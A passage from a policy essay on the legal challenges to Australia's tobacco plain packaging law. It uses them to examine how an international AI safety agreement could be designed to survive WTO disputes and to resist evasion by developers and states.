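Tobacco control has faced more legal tests than any of these agreements. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, adopted in 2003, does not specify whether health measures or trade rules take priority. In 2008, its members issued guidelines recommending that governments consider plain packaging. Australia was the first country to require it, with a 2011 law under which cigarettes must come in drab brown packs with large health warnings and the brand name in standard lettering.

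Tobacco companies and tobacco-producing countries challenged the law in three places.

| Where | Who complained | Main argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's High Court | Four tobacco groups | The government had taken their trade marks without compensation | Dismissed in August 2012, by six judges to one |
| WTO | Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia | The law restricted trade more than necessary and unjustifiably limited the use of trade marks | Australia won before a panel in June 2018 and on appeal in June 2020 |
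| Investment arbitration | Philip Morris Asia | Australia had expropriated its intellectual property | Dismissed in December 2015 without a ruling on the law itself |

The High Court plaintiffs included Philip Morris, British American Tobacco, Imperial Tobacco and Japan Tobacco, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Philip Morris Asia Ltd HK v Commonwealth Australia* (2016). Australia's constitution requires fair compensation when the government acquires property. Most of the judges held that the plain packaging law restricted the companies' use of their trade marks but gave the government no property.

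At the WTO, Ukraine suspended its case in 2015 and the other four countries continued. They argued that Australia could have raised tobacco taxes or the minimum age for buying cigarettes instead. The panel found that plain packaging helped to reduce smoking, and that the alternatives would not reduce it as much. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed and lost. The Appellate Body had stopped taking new cases by then, but judges whose terms had expired stayed on to finish this one.

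The tobacco treaty helped Australia more than the Cartagena Protocol had helped the EU. Indonesia and the Dominican Republic had never joined the tobacco treaty, yet the panel used its guidelines as evidence that plain packaging was a reasonable health measure. An agreement that is not legally binding in a dispute may therefore still count as evidence, especially if its members have recommended the challenged measure.

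### Philip Morris's move to Hong Kong

Philip Morris is an American group, and its Australian business had a Swiss owner until 2011. The American trade agreement with Australia does not let companies take governments to arbitration, and Switzerland had no investment treaty with Australia. Hong Kong did, dating from 1993. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015) records what the group did:

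- **29 April 2010.** Australia's prime minister announced that the government would introduce plain packaging.
- **3 September 2010.** The group decided to restructure.
- **23 February 2011.** It finished transferring the Australian business to Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company. Australia's treasury had said that it had no objection.
- **21 November 2011.** Parliament passed the law, and Philip Morris Asia began arbitration the same day.

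IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights* describes the claim as one for expropriation of intellectual property. The three arbitrators did not rule on its merits because they decided that bringing the claim was an abuse of rights.

The arbitrators accepted that a company may restructure to gain a treaty's protection against future disputes in general, but not to gain protection against a specific dispute that is foreseeable, which would be an abuse of that right. They considered a dispute foreseeable if there was "a reasonable prospect" that the government would adopt the measure in question, meaning more than a possibility but less than a very high probability.

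Philip Morris Asia argued that only bad faith close to fraud should count. It also said it could not have foreseen the law, because Australia changed its prime minister in June 2010 and then had a minority government. The arbitrators replied that the government had never withdrawn its plan. The company said it had restructured for tax and other business reasons too, but it did not call the decision-makers as witnesses or produce internal papers that adequately explained the business case. The arbitrators concluded that the company had restructured mainly, and perhaps only, to bring this claim.

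Australia won because Philip Morris put its Australian business under the control of a Hong Kong company too late. If it had done so in 2005, the arbitrators would probably have had to decide whether plain packaging broke the treaty. Australia spent about A$24 million on the case and recovered only about half of that.

Philip Morris used a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay to challenge Uruguay's rules requiring large health warnings and banning the sale of several versions of a brand. In July 2016 the arbitrators found that the rules were a legitimate use of Uruguay's power to protect public health, and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. One of the three arbitrators dissented in part. Governments have also begun to write tobacco exemptions into new treaties. The CPTPP, for example, lets its members block investor claims against tobacco controls.

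### Whether other governments waited

New Zealand gives the clearest evidence that these cases delayed other countries' laws. Its government announced in February 2013 that it would introduce plain packaging, but said it would watch the challenges to Australia's law first. A bill passed its first reading in February 2014 and then stalled. Parliament passed it in September 2016, nine months after Philip Morris Asia lost its case and almost two years before the WTO panel ruled. Crosbie and Thomson (2018) concluded in *Regulatory chills* that the industry's legal threats had contributed to the delay.

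Canada had dropped a plan for plain tobacco packaging in the mid-1990s, after American tobacco companies threatened a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada's Supreme Court had also struck down much of the country's tobacco advertising law in 1995, so the threat may not have been the deciding factor. Thailand and Singapore introduced plain packaging in 2019 and 2020, after the WTO panel's ruling. They may have waited for the ruling, or the timing may reflect how long new health laws usually take to spread.

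Ireland and Britain both adopted plain packaging laws in March 2015, before either international case had ended. Britain had postponed its decision in 2013, but its stated reason was to see how the policy affected smoking in Australia. There is good evidence that legal threats delayed New Zealand's law by two or three years, but weaker evidence that they delayed such laws worldwide.

The challenges to Australia's tobacco packaging law lasted almost nine years, from Philip Morris Asia's notice of arbitration to the final WTO ruling. Such a delay is serious but bearable with tobacco, because smoking harms people over decades and a late law still prevents many deaths. AI harms may be sudden, so a government that waited that long to restrict a dangerous model might act only after a disaster.

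Sudden harms could also weaken the defence that worked against Philip Morris Asia. Australia gave 19 months' notice of its law, so the arbitrators could easily find that the company had foreseen the dispute. If a government restricted an AI model within days of discovering a danger, a developer that had transferred its local data centre to a Hong Kong subsidiary a month earlier could plausibly say it had not foreseen the dispute. The arbitrators would then have to decide whether the emergency measure broke the treaty.

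## Designing an AI safety agreement that is hard to evade

A government that regulates AI on its own leaves developers free to train elsewhere, and if it bars foreign models, it risks a trade complaint. Several governments acting together could leave developers fewer places to move. Researchers have drafted agreements for this purpose, but no government has adopted one.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

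Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. It would cover all AI except what states build for sensitive purposes such as the military or intelligence. The scheme would work in five steps:

1. The organization sets minimum standards for how a country oversees its AI developers.
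2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator enforces them.
3. The organization audits the law and the regulator, and certifies the country if both are adequate.
4. Certified countries refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export AI chips and models to those countries.
5. In a stricter version, a country must put these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

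The fifth step addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a violator is costly, so each government hopes that another will do it. If every member's law already requires the punishment, a government that wants to spare a violator has to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that this could make the scheme fragile, because if one large market left, others might follow.

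The standards could require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and another to operate as a large developer. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to anyone unlicensed.

The idea comes largely from aviation. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well countries oversee air safety, and the American aviation regulator can bar airlines based in countries that fall short of the UN agency's standards. A similar system exists to combat money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, although it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

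Trager and colleagues expect that trade restrictions based on agreed standards would probably pass the WTO's necessity test. They may be too optimistic about the rest of WTO law. A careful developer in an uncertified country would be shut out because of its government, much as the United States once turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught with the approved device. The organization could reduce this risk by also certifying individual developers.

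Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest a system that could help with this, in which governments would license private regulators and each developer would have to hire one. Several governments could license the same regulator or accept its results, so a developer in an uncertified country could still show that it met the standards. The danger is that developers would pay the regulators that inspect them, so governments would have to audit those regulators. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

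The import ban is also very broad. A certified country would have to refuse a car if an engineer had used an uncertified model to design it, even though inspectors could not tell this from the car. Members of the ozone treaty abandoned a similar rule for electronics. A ban on uncertified models, and on products that contain them, would be much easier to enforce.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

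Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and want to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. Their draft has fifteen articles, and its main terms are:

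- Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Members keep every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. They normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members.
- An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, rules on disputes and can amend the treaty.
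- Members can impose trade restrictions and sanctions on a country that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. As a last resort, they can sabotage or bomb its data centres.
- A member that wants to leave gives 12 months' notice. During that time it hands over or disables its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

Members do not have to enforce the ban against outsiders themselves, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others.

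The draft covers military force more carefully than trade law. Its articles on disputes, amendments and withdrawal do not settle whether the agreement prevails over trade treaties. Members promise not to retaliate against justified "Protective Actions", such as sabotage, but the draft lists trade restrictions separately, as something to try first. Under a literal reading, a member could not punish another for disabling its data centre but could still sue it at the WTO over a chip embargo. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that its authors are not well versed in international law. A trade lawyer could fix much of this, but not all.

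### What governments have agreed

Governments have accepted far less than either proposal. The Council of Europe reports that its Framework Convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, and the EU ratified it that May. It takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and the convention has no trade measures against countries that haven't joined.

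The convention's exemptions would matter most for advanced AI. According to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, the convention does not cover national defence and allows exceptions for national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it privately for months before the convention clearly applied.

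National laws often have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds recurring exemptions for defence and national security, and notes that governments frequently regulate AI in these fields through unpublished rules. The convention also lets countries choose how to deal with companies. The Dutch Treaty Database records, for example, that Ukraine declared it would take "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's duties directly to companies.

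Britain wants a new agreement. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
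- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement includes no penalties or trade measures and leaves open whether the international agreement would be legally binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain may therefore have to negotiate standards it has not yet tried to enforce at home.

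Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account was that AI should always remain under human control.

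### Which developers and models to cover

Negotiators have to decide what brings a developer under the agreement. They could choose the place of training, the company's nationality or the sale of the model in a member country. They would probably also set a size threshold to exempt small developers.

Computing power is a convenient threshold because inspectors can measure it before training begins, when no one can reliably predict what the finished model will do. But a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched in five years with about 4 × 10²¹, which is below even the level at which their draft requires monitoring.

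The draft treaty restricts research into more efficient training and lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Requiring every member to ratify each change would be too slow.

### What a few states can change among themselves

Suppose ten WTO members sign an AI agreement that lets them refuse uncertified models. They might add a conflict clause that ranks the agreement above their trade treaties. The clause would work much better among the ten than against countries that haven't signed.

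Article 30 of the Vienna Convention sets the default rules for successive treaties on the same subject. The later treaty generally prevails between two states that have joined both, but the earlier one still governs relations between a state that has joined both and a state that has joined only the earlier one. Article 34 adds that a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. The ten members' promises to one another therefore do not remove any of the WTO rights of a country outside the AI agreement.

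Article 41 lets some parties to a treaty modify it among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit this. The change must not affect the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose, and the states making it must notify the others. The ten could try to use this article to give up their right to object to one another's AI tests.

Even that might not bind a WTO panel. In a 2015 dispute between Guatemala and Peru over farm duties, the Appellate Body said that the WTO's own rules on amendments, waivers and regional agreements prevail over Article 41. It also doubted that members could give up their right to bring WTO disputes, except to settle a particular case. A panel might therefore disregard promises among the ten not to sue one another, though the promises would still discourage them from suing.

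It is safer to write the priority into the trade treaties themselves. USMCA does this for several environmental agreements, including the ozone treaty. A member may take a measure to comply with one of these agreements even if the measure conflicts with USMCA, as long as its main purpose is not to impose a disguised restriction on trade. The ten could add a similar clause to their trade and investment agreements with one another. The clause would have to cover promises on source code and digital services as well as tariffs. They could also ask the outsider to accept it in return for better market access.

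A WTO waiver like the one for conflict diamonds would give the most certainty against an outsider that refuses. The ten could in theory win a vote with 115 more members' support, but in practice the outsider could probably block the waiver by objecting. A binding UN Security Council resolution would be stronger, because duties under the UN Charter override all other treaties, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

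The ten could also agree to take all disputes about their AI measures to one body with its own technical staff. This would reduce forum shopping but not eliminate it. In 2006 the Appellate Body ruled that a WTO panel could not decline a case about Mexico's soft-drink taxes, although Mexico wanted a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement to hear the wider dispute. Faster procedures might do more to keep disputes in the new body. The MIRI draft gives an accused member five days to explain itself, whereas WTO consultations normally last 60 days.

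Withdrawal is harder to control, because a country could join, buy chips and then leave to train whatever it liked. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, which usually wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Their requirement that a departing state give up its chips is less convincing, since a government leaving to build advanced AI would have little reason to comply. They also discuss remote switches with which the United States and China could disable each other's chips. These would be more credible, but each government would have to accept a rival's control over its data centres.

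### Ten members and one outsider

Suppose the ten include the main producers of advanced chips. An eleventh country, the host, has large data centres and stays out. All eleven are in the WTO. A developer based in one of the ten wants to avoid a safety review that would cost it $200 million. It expects to earn $10 billion from its next model, $8 billion of it in the ten countries. The ten can choose among four rules:

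- **Training licence.** No one may train a large model in a member country without a licence.
- **Certification for sale.** No one may offer a large model in a member country until it has passed a review, wherever the developer trained it.
- **Chip control.** No one may ship advanced chips from a member country to the host, or rent them to unlicensed developers.
- **Parent duty.** A company based in a member country must have its large models reviewed, even if a foreign subsidiary trains them.

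| Rule | Train in the host and sell online | Release the weights from the host | Move headquarters to the host | Challenge the rule at the WTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence | Fails | Fails | Fails if training moves too | Holds |
| Certification for sale | Holds | Mostly fails | Holds | Probably holds if each developer can qualify |
| Chip control | Works slowly | Works only before training | Works slowly | Doubtful |
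| Parent duty | Holds for members' companies | Holds for members' companies | Fails unless the duty follows the company | Probably holds |

If training in the host country costs an extra $50 million, the developer saves $150 million by avoiding a licence at home. Once the ten countries also require certification for sale, it would have to give up $8 billion in revenue to save that $150 million. The ten would still need to find and block unapproved services, but a company with paying customers and local bank accounts is fairly easy to find.

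Chip controls would take much longer to work because the host country already has chips. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform them in a little over a day, and could finish a run a hundred times larger in about four months. An embargo would therefore limit later generations of models more than the next one.

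A developer that releases its model's weights for free has no sales to lose if the ten countries ban the model. The ten could stop their cloud companies from offering it and their businesses from using it, but they could not retrieve private copies. The parent duty would deter a company with offices and assets in the ten countries, but it would not apply to a company founded in the host country. Only chip controls could hinder that company, and only before it trained the model.

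**Moving headquarters.** Moving headquarters would not avoid certification for sale, which applies to every company. The parent duty, however, needs a rule against evasion. Under American tax law, a foreign company that takes over an American one can still count as American if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the foreign company. The ten could define a developer's home in a similar way, but the rule would not cover companies founded in the host.

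The host could challenge the agreement's rules at the WTO. The training licence is the safest of the four because it applies equally to everyone who trains in a member country. Certification for sale has a fair chance of surviving if the ten members accept reliable evidence from individual developers in the host. The host would struggle to show that the parent duty is discriminatory, because it mostly regulates members' own companies. But the host could forbid local subsidiaries to comply with that duty, as the EU did in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba.

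Chip control is the hardest to defend. The ten would probably have to rely on GATT's security exception, and no panel has yet ruled on China's complaint about similar American controls. The ten might keep the embargo even if they lost, since the host probably buys more from them than they buy from it.

Certification for sale and the parent duty together stop most commercial evasion, and both have a reasonable legal defence. The ten would still need the training licence, because without it one of them could become a haven. Adding chip control makes it harder for a company in the host to train and release a dangerous model, but it weakens the legal position. Even all four rules would not stop such a company from using chips that the host already had.

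The result would be very different if the outsider were the United States or China, because either could train and sell models at home without the ten, and the United States could respond with tariffs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but no one restrained the rest of the world, they think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

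### Protectionism and the rich countries' club

A country outside the agreement could reasonably suspect that its members were protecting their own developers, for instance by reviewing their own companies' models first. Safeguards that the first American shrimp ban lacked, such as written reasons and appeals, would address much of this suspicion. The certifying body would reassure outsiders even more if it sometimes rejected developers from member countries.

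The complaint that rich states would run the agreement is harder to answer. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can amend the treaty without the consent of other members, who can only make recommendations. Trager and colleagues would give poorer countries seats on the board but might reserve some seats for the leading AI states, as the UN's nuclear agency does for leading nuclear states. They argue that powerful countries may not join without extra influence. This is probably true, but a poorer country would still have little reason to join unless it got something in return.

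An AI agreement could also offer its members practical help. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could monitor developers for governments that cannot afford their own regulator. In a small example from aviation, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States provided training in Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit found problems there. The ozone treaty's fund suggests that money would also matter. An AI agreement might offer members cheap access to approved models and computing power, which would be most attractive to countries without large developers.

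### Cheating and released weights

A government might secretly help its own developers break the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on this. It aims to make violations much harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, rather than to detect every violation.

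Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find those with around 10,000 H100 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their draft agreement weakens inspections by requiring the whole Executive Council to consent before a suspected site is inspected, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence to compensate, which may reassure those two governments more than it reassures other members.

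Trager's scheme depends more on trust because national regulators inspect their own developers. This protects trade secrets and may be the only arrangement that leading AI states would accept. But a regulator could overlook violations by a company that its government wanted to succeed, and an auditor who examined only the country's laws and procedures might not detect this.

No agreement can recall weights that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had openly released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models but ban further training of them above 10²³ operations. That would limit large improvements, though not smaller changes such as removing a model's safeguards. The ten countries could also treat publishing weights as a sale, even when the developer charges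 nothing, and require the review before release. This would work for developers with something to lose in the ten countries, but not for a company in the host that had its own chips and wanted no foreign customers.
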